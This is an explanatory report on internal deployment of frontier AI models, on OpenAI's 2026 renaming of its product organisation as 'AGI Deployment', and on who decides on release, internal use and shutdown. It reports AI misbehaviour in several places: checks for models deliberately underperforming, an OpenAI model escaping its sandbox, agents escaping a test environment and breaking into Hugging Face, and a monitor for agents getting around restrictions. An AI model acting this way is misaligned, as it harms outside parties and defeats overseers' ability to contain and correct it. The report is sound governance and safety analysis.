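# Internal deployment of frontier AI systems and the renaming of product teams as "AGI deployment"

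## What counts as internal deployment?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it. External deployment, or release, means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, from a few partners to the whole public. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, sell access to their models, but their own staff usually work with a new model before any customer does, typically by months according to Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. Some models never reach the public.

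Internal deployment drew wider interest in March 2026, when OpenAI renamed its product organisation "AGI Deployment". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary.) People had already disputed for some time what "deployment" covers. Outsiders know little about how developers use their own models, and most of what they know comes from the developers.

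### From training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's early history in unusual detail, which makes the model a good example. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests.

Anthropic first pretrained the model on a mixture of internet text, other datasets and text written by other models, then used post-training to shape it into an assistant with the character and values the company wanted. This produced a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and Anthropic has extra security on the machines that hold them.

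At this stage, "the model" is several versions. Developers save snapshots during training, and the one staff use one month may behave differently from the one customers eventually get. Developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. They don't release it to outsiders because it would help anyone who made such a request. Staff use it for research and for testing what the model can do. If a model refuses a question about a dangerous pathogen, testers can't tell whether it could have answered.

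With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Early signs of Mythos Preview's strength made the company more cautious, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use. It worried that a misbehaving agent could damage its systems. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. During the review, Anthropic restricted the model to a small testing group and kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. For instance, they looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities, and security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended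 going ahead.

Internal use began on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic made the first early version of the model available to its staff. Anthropic says they came to use it broadly, often giving it more access and checking on it less frequently than they had with its predecessors.

Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview six weeks later, on 7 April. It announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered access to partner organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only. Some external pilot users had already worked with early versions, and outside testers, including government organisations, had examined the model.

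Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. On 9 June 2026 it released a newer model to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted partners only as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes these as two configurations of one model, with the same weights but different safeguards, and mentions "extensive internal use" before release. Some customers also had early access and, according to Anthropic, ran their own tests. One of Fable 5's safeguards sends certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also share the same weights, according to its September *System Card* (2026).

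OpenAI also releases models in stages. It gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, and paying customers and software developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

These stages overlap. A company can offer a model to the public with strict safeguards, give vetted partners access to the same weights with looser ones, and use them internally, all at the same time. Definitions that treat internal deployment as the stage before release do not fit this case well.

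### Exclusive access or privileged work

The most widely used definition depends on who has access. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same wording but add that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, quotes several definitions, including a similar one from Meta's safety policy. Pistillo, a co-author of the Apollo report, notes that the exclusivity can be temporary or last for a model's whole life, and that the work can be anything from legal or personnel tasks to research.

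Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject this definition and instead define internal deployment by the work a model does. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" within the company, which are tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure for development and deployment. Most of their concerns apply whether or not customers can use the same model. They focus on how much autonomy the company gives the model and what controls the company has in place.

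The two definitions come apart as follows.

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model that only the developer's staff can use | Counts | Counts if it does privileged tasks |
| A public model with extra permissions inside the company | Does not count, on the plain reading | Counts if it does privileged tasks |
| An unreleased model lent to an outside partner | Stops counting once the partner has access | The developer's own privileged use still counts |

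The disagreement over models that only staff can use is small, because Charnock and colleagues think such a model is very likely to do privileged tasks anyway. But their list of privileged tasks fits AI research better than other sensitive work. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that gives a highly capable system detailed behavioural data about its users, including their emotional responses and social connections, to make a product more engaging. That high-stakes internal use is hard to find on the list.

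The choice matters most for a public model with extra permissions. Suppose a developer takes a model anyone can subscribe to and lets it read and change the company's private code and launch training runs. A customer's chatbot can't do any of this on the developer's servers. If "exclusively" refers to the model, this arrangement falls outside the definition, which is Charnock and colleagues' main complaint.

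Stix and colleagues write about AI systems rather than models, and they count the prompts and databases around a model as part of the system. A public model connected to private tools is then arguably a different system, one that only the developer has, so it could still count as internal deployment. But almost every in-house set-up has its own prompts and data, so on this reading the word "exclusively" would exclude very little.

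Sharing an unreleased model with a partner causes a different problem. Under a strict reading of the exclusivity definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed when the first outside pilot users got access, even if nothing changed for the Anthropic engineers using it that day. That seems wrong for a term meant to identify risks inside the company. Acharya and Delaney loosen the condition to allow for "a few external experts given access by the company", in the wording Pistillo quotes. This covers outside testers, but it does not clearly cover partner organisations that use the model to defend their own software, and it does not specify how many experts count as "a few".

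Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. An unreleased model is one that only its developer can use. Charnock and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and they say unreleased models matter in particular because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what such a model can do, and therefore what a thief could do with it. By these definitions, Mythos Preview was both unreleased and internally deployed until outsiders got access. After that, it was still internally deployed but no longer unreleased.

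This report's definition is broader than theirs because it does not require a privileged task. One drawback is that it also covers an employee asking the company's public chatbot to tidy up an email. Most internal deployment in this sense is harmless, and how much any case matters depends on what the model can do and what it has permission to access.

### Where testing ends and use begins

Kwon and Casper argue that the boundary between testing and deployment is hard to draw because the same activity often serves both purposes. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug gets the bug fixed and also learns how good the model is. Software companies call this "dogfooding". Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover many of their systems' abilities this way, including harmful ones.

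Anthropic's own wording reflects the overlap between evaluation and use. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Mythos Preview, the company gave staff several snapshots for what it called "provisional internal use and evaluation", in a passage that Pistillo quotes. More and more staff began using them, so it would be difficult to say exactly when evaluation became use.

Testing and internal use overlapped for Mythos Preview. One check in its 24-hour review ran the model on a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents. Monitored internal use also served as a test, and a more revealing one. Anthropic reports that the most concerning behaviour it eventually saw from the model emerged only there, and that the review had missed it.

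Anthropic's explanation for the miss suggests that haste was only part of the problem. The short window encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures, and more time would help with that. But the worst behaviours were rare, so finding them took a very large number of sessions, and the automated auditor struggled to simulate the very long sessions in which they tended to appear. A longer review also can't resolve the conflict between keeping the model to a small group, which protects the company, and testing it in the variety of situations it will meet in ordinary work, which requires a large group. This is one developer's retrospective on one model, but the reasoning would apply to any company that tests agents on a small scale before using them on a large one.

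A model can pass from testing into use without any decision or event that anyone would call deployment. Kwon and Casper describe how this might happen. A product has to stay fairly stable because customers build on it, but a company can change an in-house tool every day. The company trains the tool further on private code, connects it to other models, and splits off variants for particular jobs, and each step looks minor. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March, people have come to rely on the system, and it may be substantially more capable than the version the company assessed.

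A company can give internal deployment a date by requiring a model to pass a review before staff use it. Anthropic did so with its 24-hour review and intends to repeat it for future models. OpenAI reports that it introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, meaning that staff cannot start using the model until the evaluation is complete. However, the date applies only to the snapshot that passed. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview at several points in response to what it saw, and the version it described as final was not the one it had reviewed in February.

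Treating every experiment as a deployment would settle when deployment begins, but Kwon and Casper warn that drawing the line in the wrong place could burden legitimate research. Charnock and colleagues would instead have developers report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days, so that nobody has to identify when deployment began. This works for reporting, but it is less helpful to a company that must decide when its safeguards have to be in place, or to a court applying a statute with its own definition of "deploy".

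In the name of a company team, "deployment" usually refers to products and customers. Safety researchers also use it for a model's use inside the company that developed it. OpenAI uses the word both ways in its writing about GPT-6 Astra. In one document, it discusses securing its "internal development and deployment" of the model. In another, it warns that a model might take harmful actions without authorisation in "both internal development and external deployment", which treats everything before release as development and reserves "deployment" for release to outsiders. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name alone whether a team called AGI Deployment has any say over what the company's own agents do or is only in charge of what customers see.

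## What did OpenAI rename, and what does the new name mean?

In March 2026, OpenAI changed the name of the side of the company that ran its products and business from Applications to AGI Deployment. All of the group's publicly known work concerned customers, and nothing suggests that it decided how OpenAI's own staff could use unreleased models.

### From Applications to AGI Deployment

OpenAI set up its Applications group in May 2025, when it hired Fidji Simo to run it. Simo was then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, chief executive Sam Altman said the group combined existing business teams "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". Simo became "CEO of Applications" and reported to Altman, who kept direct control of research, computing and safety.

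Simo's job soon grew. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, says the role covered more than half of OpenAI's workforce. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight*, says Simo oversaw much of the core business while Altman concentrated on research and computing power. Under Simo, OpenAI put advertising into ChatGPT, launched a health version, and started work on a "superapp" combining ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the web browser Atlas.

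In March 2026, OpenAI was renaming Simo's product organisation "AGI Deployment", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relies on The Information's reporting. Other changes came at the same time. The Information reported that Altman told staff OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud, and would shut down its video app Sora, which employees had complained was a drag on computing resources. Altman also gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams.

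OpenAI does not seem to have announced the renaming publicly. On 2 April, OpenAI (2026) published a message from Simo about buying the technology talk show TBPN, but it does not use the new name. The change in Simo's own title is better supported. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) confirms that it changed from CEO of applications to CEO of AGI deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, based on an internal memo, calls Simo "head of AGI deployment".

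It is less certain how much of the company the name covered. "Product organisation" could mean everything Simo ran, including sales and finance, or only the teams that built ChatGPT and the other products. The title suggests the broader meaning. The reports mention no new staff or powers that came with the name.

Simo held the new title for only a few months, and was on leave for most of them:

- **3 April 2026.** OpenAI announced that Simo was taking several weeks of medical leave. Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and president, took over the product organisation. According to Axios, three other executives divided up business and operations: Sarah Friar, who ran finance, Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and Jason Kwon, who was in charge of strategy.
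- **May 2026.** Brockman took charge of product strategy permanently and merged ChatGPT, Codex and the API (the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models) into one product organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Thibault Sottiaux, who had built Codex, took over the core product. Nick Turley moved from running ChatGPT to products for businesses, and Ashley Alexander moved from health to consumer products, as The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* reports. OpenAI said that Simo had helped plan the changes and would return.
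- **9 July 2026.** Simo announced that she would not return full-time and would become a part-time adviser. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report on an internal memo, said that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would split her duties.

None of these reports names a new CEO of AGI deployment. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) describes Brockman's share as the "ChatGPT product business". Brockman's influence soon went beyond products. In August, Dresser and former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap announced their departures in the same week, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes Brockman as building a new leadership team. Brockman phoned Dresser to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

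It is unclear whether any part of OpenAI still has the name in December 2026. The August coverage uses it only for Simo's old job, and not consistently. On 11 August Fortune (2026) wrote that Simo had stepped down as CEO of Applications, but three days later it gave the title as "CEO of AGI deployment" (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI announced Dresser's successor that month, Brockman referred to "our revenue organization". The most likely explanation is that the name lapsed when Simo's job was broken up, but no public statement from OpenAI settles it.

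### Why "AGI"?

OpenAI may have chosen the name because it believed AGI had arrived or was close. Altman's March memo has some of this tone. He wrote that "things are moving faster than many of us expected" and told staff to expect a model within weeks that could "really accelerate the economy".

But OpenAI did not act as though it already had AGI. In summer 2026, the description attached to its home page still said that its research "will eventually lead to" AGI, though this is weak evidence because companies often leave old text on their websites. Brockman's statements in September are stronger evidence. He said that GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*) and declared the start of an "AGI era" (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). This announcement would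 have been odd if the company had already thought its models were AGI in March. At most, the new name anticipated AGI, since a company can set up a team to deploy something it has not built yet.

The name may instead describe a product strategy. Reuters gives a similar reason, without attributing it to anyone at OpenAI. It says executives had been focusing on research areas including robotics and AGI while the company tried to combine more of its capabilities in a single superapp, and that Simo's title changed to reflect that shift. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, similarly took the reorganisation at the time to mean that the only AGI that mattered to the leading labs was "Work AGI".

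The unit's actions fit this fairly well. In March Simo told staff that OpenAI could no longer chase "side quests". The company then closed Sora, put plans for erotica in ChatGPT on hold and scaled back a shopping feature that Simo had doubted, according to The Information. Brockman said on a podcast that OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for a personal assistant and Codex, The Next Web reports. Most of what remained went to agents. Dresser told staff in a memo quoted by The Decoder that Spud would improve all of OpenAI's core products, and called it a step towards "the next generation of work". In a May memo, Brockman promised "a single agentic platform". On the day Simo's departure became public, OpenAI merged Codex into its desktop app and introduced an agent for office work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*.

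The fit is imperfect, though. Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and told staff to refocus on ChatGPT, so the strategy was under way three months before the renaming. Simo's organisation also sold advertising and bought a talk show, neither of which has much to do with AGI on any definition.

The name may also have been a signal to investors, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. In April The Information expected the sale late in 2026, but by August Fortune expected it in 2027. In May The Next Web gave a target valuation of about $852 billion. The Next Web argues that a single platform is easier to explain to investors than a collection of apps, but that is a reason to merge the products, not to put "AGI" in the name of a department. The renaming also came out through reporting on an internal memo, which is a strangely quiet way to impress investors. They would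 still have seen the title in news stories about Simo, so it may have impressed them even if nobody planned it.

It seems more plausible that the new name was a signal to staff. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and people who work on subscriptions and advertising could easily feel remote from it. Calling their department AGI Deployment tied their work to the mission while management was cancelling projects that some of them had built. However, no published memo or interview gives this as the reason.

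Of these explanations, product strategy has the most support, because an established news agency reports it and the unit's decisions are mostly consistent with it. OpenAI could have chosen the name for that reason and also to motivate staff.

"Deployment" has a more ordinary source in how OpenAI describes itself. The company says it was "founded as a research and deployment company" (OpenAI, 2026), and its home page is titled "Research & Deployment". In this division of work, research produces the models and deployment gets them to users, which is nearly how Altman described Applications in 2025.

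OpenAI also uses "AGI" loosely elsewhere. In a listing on its jobs page, *Careers at OpenAI*, it says its customer support department is building "the very first post-AGI support team". Another team deploys models in high-stakes settings and uses what it learns to shape later models. In an advertisement for a job on that team, *Deployed Researcher, Strategic Deployment*, OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI that can transform the economy. So it would be a mistake to read a precise technical claim into the name of a department.

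### AGI in OpenAI's Charter and its agreements with Microsoft

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, formally defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more demanding than the phrase on the home page, "a system that can solve human-level problems", which a good chess program might satisfy. The Charter definition's focus on economic value also helps explain why a company would associate AGI with office agents.

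OpenAI's Charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Because the promise depends on the other project's progress, the name of OpenAI's product team doesn't affect it.

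A great deal of money once depended on the word "AGI" in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Microsoft first invested in 2019, and its licence covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, so by declaring AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. That test did not measure whether a system could outperform people at most work.

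OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, until 2032. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

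These terms were in force when OpenAI renamed Simo's organisation. The new name had no effect under the terms the companies announced, because a department's name is not a declaration of AGI, and even a declaration would have had no effect until the panel agreed.

In April 2026, about a month after the renaming, OpenAI and Microsoft announced another amendment to their agreement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. By the time Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, OpenAI could no longer end its payments by showing that it had achieved AGI. This probably made it easier for an executive to make the claim in public.

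### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI added to the confusion in May 2026 when it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that installs AI systems at other companies. OpenAI controls it and owns a majority, but it also has outside investors, whereas AGI Deployment was a department of OpenAI. The private equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 investment and consulting firms that are partners in the business. It started with more than $4 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro to supply it with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

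According to OpenAI, a typical project starts with engineers from the Deployment Company looking for where AI could be most useful to a customer. They and the customer's managers then choose a few tasks to start with. The engineers work inside the customer's organisation to build and test a system that connects OpenAI's models to the organisation's data and tools.

The business seems to have grown out of a planned joint venture with private equity firms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) says Lightcap was to oversee the venture in a new role reporting directly to Altman. If so, the venture was outside Simo's chain of command before it launched.

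The Deployment Company's work is external deployment because customers outside OpenAI use the models. A retailer that runs an OpenAI agent on its own private systems might still reasonably call that deployment internal.

### AGI and superintelligence teams at other companies

Several of OpenAI's competitors also have teams with "AGI" or "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) in their names. The main teams build models, which OpenAI's AGI Deployment did not do.

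| Team | Origin | Work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI Deployment | New name for an existing organisation, March 2026 | Products and business |
| Amazon's AGI organisation | New central group built partly from existing Alexa teams, 2023 | Research and models, which Amazon sells and uses in its products |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | New division that absorbed existing teams, June 2025 | Research and products |
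| Microsoft's MAI Superintelligence Team | New team within Microsoft AI, November 2025 | Research and models |

Amazon formed its AGI organisation under Rohit Prasad, previously the head scientist for its voice assistant Alexa. The group developed Amazon's Nova models, which customers can rent through the company's cloud service. In December 2025 Amazon put the group, along with the company's chip design and quantum computing teams, under Peter DeSantis, a longtime executive at the cloud business. This placed the AGI group with other long-term technical work, apart from the departments that sell to consumers.

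Meta's division is the closest to a mixture of a new organization and a new label for existing staff. Mark Zuckerberg created it after hiring Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead it. It combined Meta's long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, and the teams that built AI into Meta's products with a new group to develop the most advanced models.

Microsoft announced its team within days of its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own for the first time. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, leads the team. He says it aims for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and serve particular human needs, such as medical diagnosis.

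In all three cases, the teams with the ambitious word in their names are trying to build what it describes. OpenAI gave the word to the people who sell the results, while its model builders are still called Research. Hinchliffe compares Simo's job to that of Daniela Amodei, whose title at Anthropic is president.

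## Who decides on release and on internal use after such a reorganisation?

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on releasing a model and on deploying a powerful new agent inside the company. Renaming the product organisation did not change this. The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules are fairly clear about release but much vaguer about internal use.

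### Four decisions at OpenAI

A developer has to decide separately whether to start using a model internally, widen its permissions, release it, and stop using it.

Release has the clearest procedure. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the group thinks the model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, it also reviews a report on those safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

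The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also act without waiting for the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

When tests are inconclusive, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that management appoints, can still end up deciding whether a rule applies. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could act alone over long periods, and that this one had shown no such ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI based that conclusion on indirect tests and on expert judgments, including the group's, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel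 of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of not following its own plan.

OpenAI kept the release decision. The US government reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, but Constantin notes that the review scheme was voluntary and expressly not a form of advance clearance.

The same procedure applies to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they represent a substantial advance in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. The CEO or a designee therefore decides whether staff can start using such an agent. The framework doesn't specify who decides when a model is a smaller advance.

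OpenAI's later documents do not fill this gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, says that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but doesn't say who approves it. For details of governance, it refers readers to the older framework. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the alignment evaluations the model had to pass first, but doesn't say who judged the results.

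Responsibility for widening a model's permissions is even less clear. OpenAI requires a new review when a "significant change in the deployment conditions" makes the earlier reports out of date. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), releasing the weights and adding significant features. Letting an in-house agent launch training runs could also qualify, but OpenAI does not list it. OpenAI initially restricted the use of Astra, then gave staff broader access to it as a coding agent. The section does not identify who decided when to end the restricted period.

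Individual employees make some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses an agent's session when it seems to be getting around a restriction. The employee who started the session then reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI has stopped internal use several times. In one case, it paused access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods, after the model found a way out of its sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain it). OpenAI built the monitor after the pause and later restored limited access. Its account uses "we" throughout, so it is unclear whether the research leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman ordered the pause. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who called the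 model "well loved" and said that withdrawing it had hurt "internal acceleration".

Other stops followed a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role, according to Fortune (2026). In August, the company also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

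OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's rule for emergencies. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No other decision about internal use is assigned as clearly, and this one doesn't involve the CEO.

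OpenAI resumed a large training run on 28 August after weeks on hold, but did not name the person who approved it. Altman was at least closely involved in the slowdown. He told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down", in an interview that thezvi quotes.

| Decision | Who decides at OpenAI | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Start internal use | The CEO or a designee, for significant new agents | Who approves other models |
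| Widen permissions | The CEO or a designee, if the change requires a new review | Whether new permissions inside the company require one |
| Release | The CEO or a designee, though the board can reverse the decision | Whether the CEO has designated anyone |
| Stop | Safety, security and research teams in an emergency, and otherwise presumably the CEO | Who can approve a restart |

OpenAI's main framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Some of these assignments may therefore have changed or be about to change.

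### Where the safety teams report

The people who advise on these decisions reported to several new bosses in 2026. When Altman stopped overseeing safety and security directly in March, he told staff he wanted to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to The Information. Safety reportedly moved to the research organisation and security to the scaling organisation. The evidence for safety's move is stronger, because the head of research announced safety's next reorganisation.

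OpenAI moved its safety teams under research in July, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. His responsibilities had included tests for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relies on Wired for the memo and adds that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years.

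In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, gives both accounts and says the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

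In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, and the accounts differ mainly on whether those people still form a team. Constantin's original article, which The Next Web published without first asking OpenAI for comment, argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI in effect replied that Jain has it. That is somewhat reassuring, but Jain also has to run the rest of safety. The May governance document mentions a "Head of Preparedness" who can propose changes to it, but the spokesperson's statement does not.

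After these changes, the specialists on catastrophic risks reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese, who presumably reported to Chen. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Glaese briefed reporters in September on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Glaese also had responsibilities for research, so a disagreement between safety and research could be left to one person to decide, though this doesn't show that anyone softened a finding.

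### The Safety and Security Committee

The main check from outside management is the Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee, along with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

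The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the corporation. According to Delaware News (2025), terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general let the committee demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns included "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones.

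Kolter testified in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. This testimony appears in a review that Calvin co-wrote for Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

The committee's power over internal use is much less certain. Delaware's terms let it oversee practices in both "model development and deployment", which should include what happens before release, but the strongest measure they spell out is halting a release. A power to require safeguards may or may not extend to shutting down an internal agent. Not For Private Gain says the committee also has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security, but that OpenAI has not explained how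 it interprets those words.

The Hugging Face attack was an obvious case for the committee, since the agents were operating inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known of the earlier warning signs or had any part in the decisions that preceded the attack. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The committee's members are part-time, so they probably depend on the company for most of their information.

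In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. Christiano can attend meetings of the corporation's board but cannot vote. The Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". That wording clearly includes internal use, but it does not by itself give the committee the power to stop it.

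### Did the renamed organisation control internal use?

The renaming may have left decisions on internal use to the leaders of research and infrastructure. This is an inference from the fact that AGI Deployment ran products and business, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have said so.

There is decent evidence for this. Research, computing and safety were outside the organisation from the start. The emergency rule from August 2026 sends alerts about internal agents to safety, security and research, and does not mention a product team. The measures OpenAI took after the Hugging Face attack, such as isolating its research computers from the internet, were also changes to research infrastructure.

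Formally, however, the CEO, not the head of research, decides whether to start using a significant new agent. Under the framework, the CEO can delegate this decision to anyone, including the head of products.

OpenAI's products and internal tools also overlap, since it sells Codex and its staff use it too. The company simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to compare Astra with an older model. A product team that changes how Codex asks for permission, or what it can do without asking, could change how agents behave inside OpenAI without anyone treating this as a decision about internal deployment. Greg Brockman's takeover of Simo's products further blurred the line between products and internal tools, because his influence went well beyond those products.

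The inference is probably right about day-to-day control but too simple about formal authority. The new name does not appear to have changed who decides on internal use. Altman's handover of safety and security in the same month is more likely to have affected who hears about a problem first.

### Should safety teams sit inside research?

The argument for putting safety inside research is that safety staff can get involved earlier and understand more of what they see. For example, when OpenAI staff found that the company's long-running model became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, they trained it to remember them better. A separate review team could have refused to approve the model but would have struggled to fix the problem. Some of the monitoring also depends on detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and these are hard to build without the people who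 train the model.

Chen's reorganisation follows this approach, and OpenAI calls alignment central to its research programme. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the corporation, testified at the Musk trial that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

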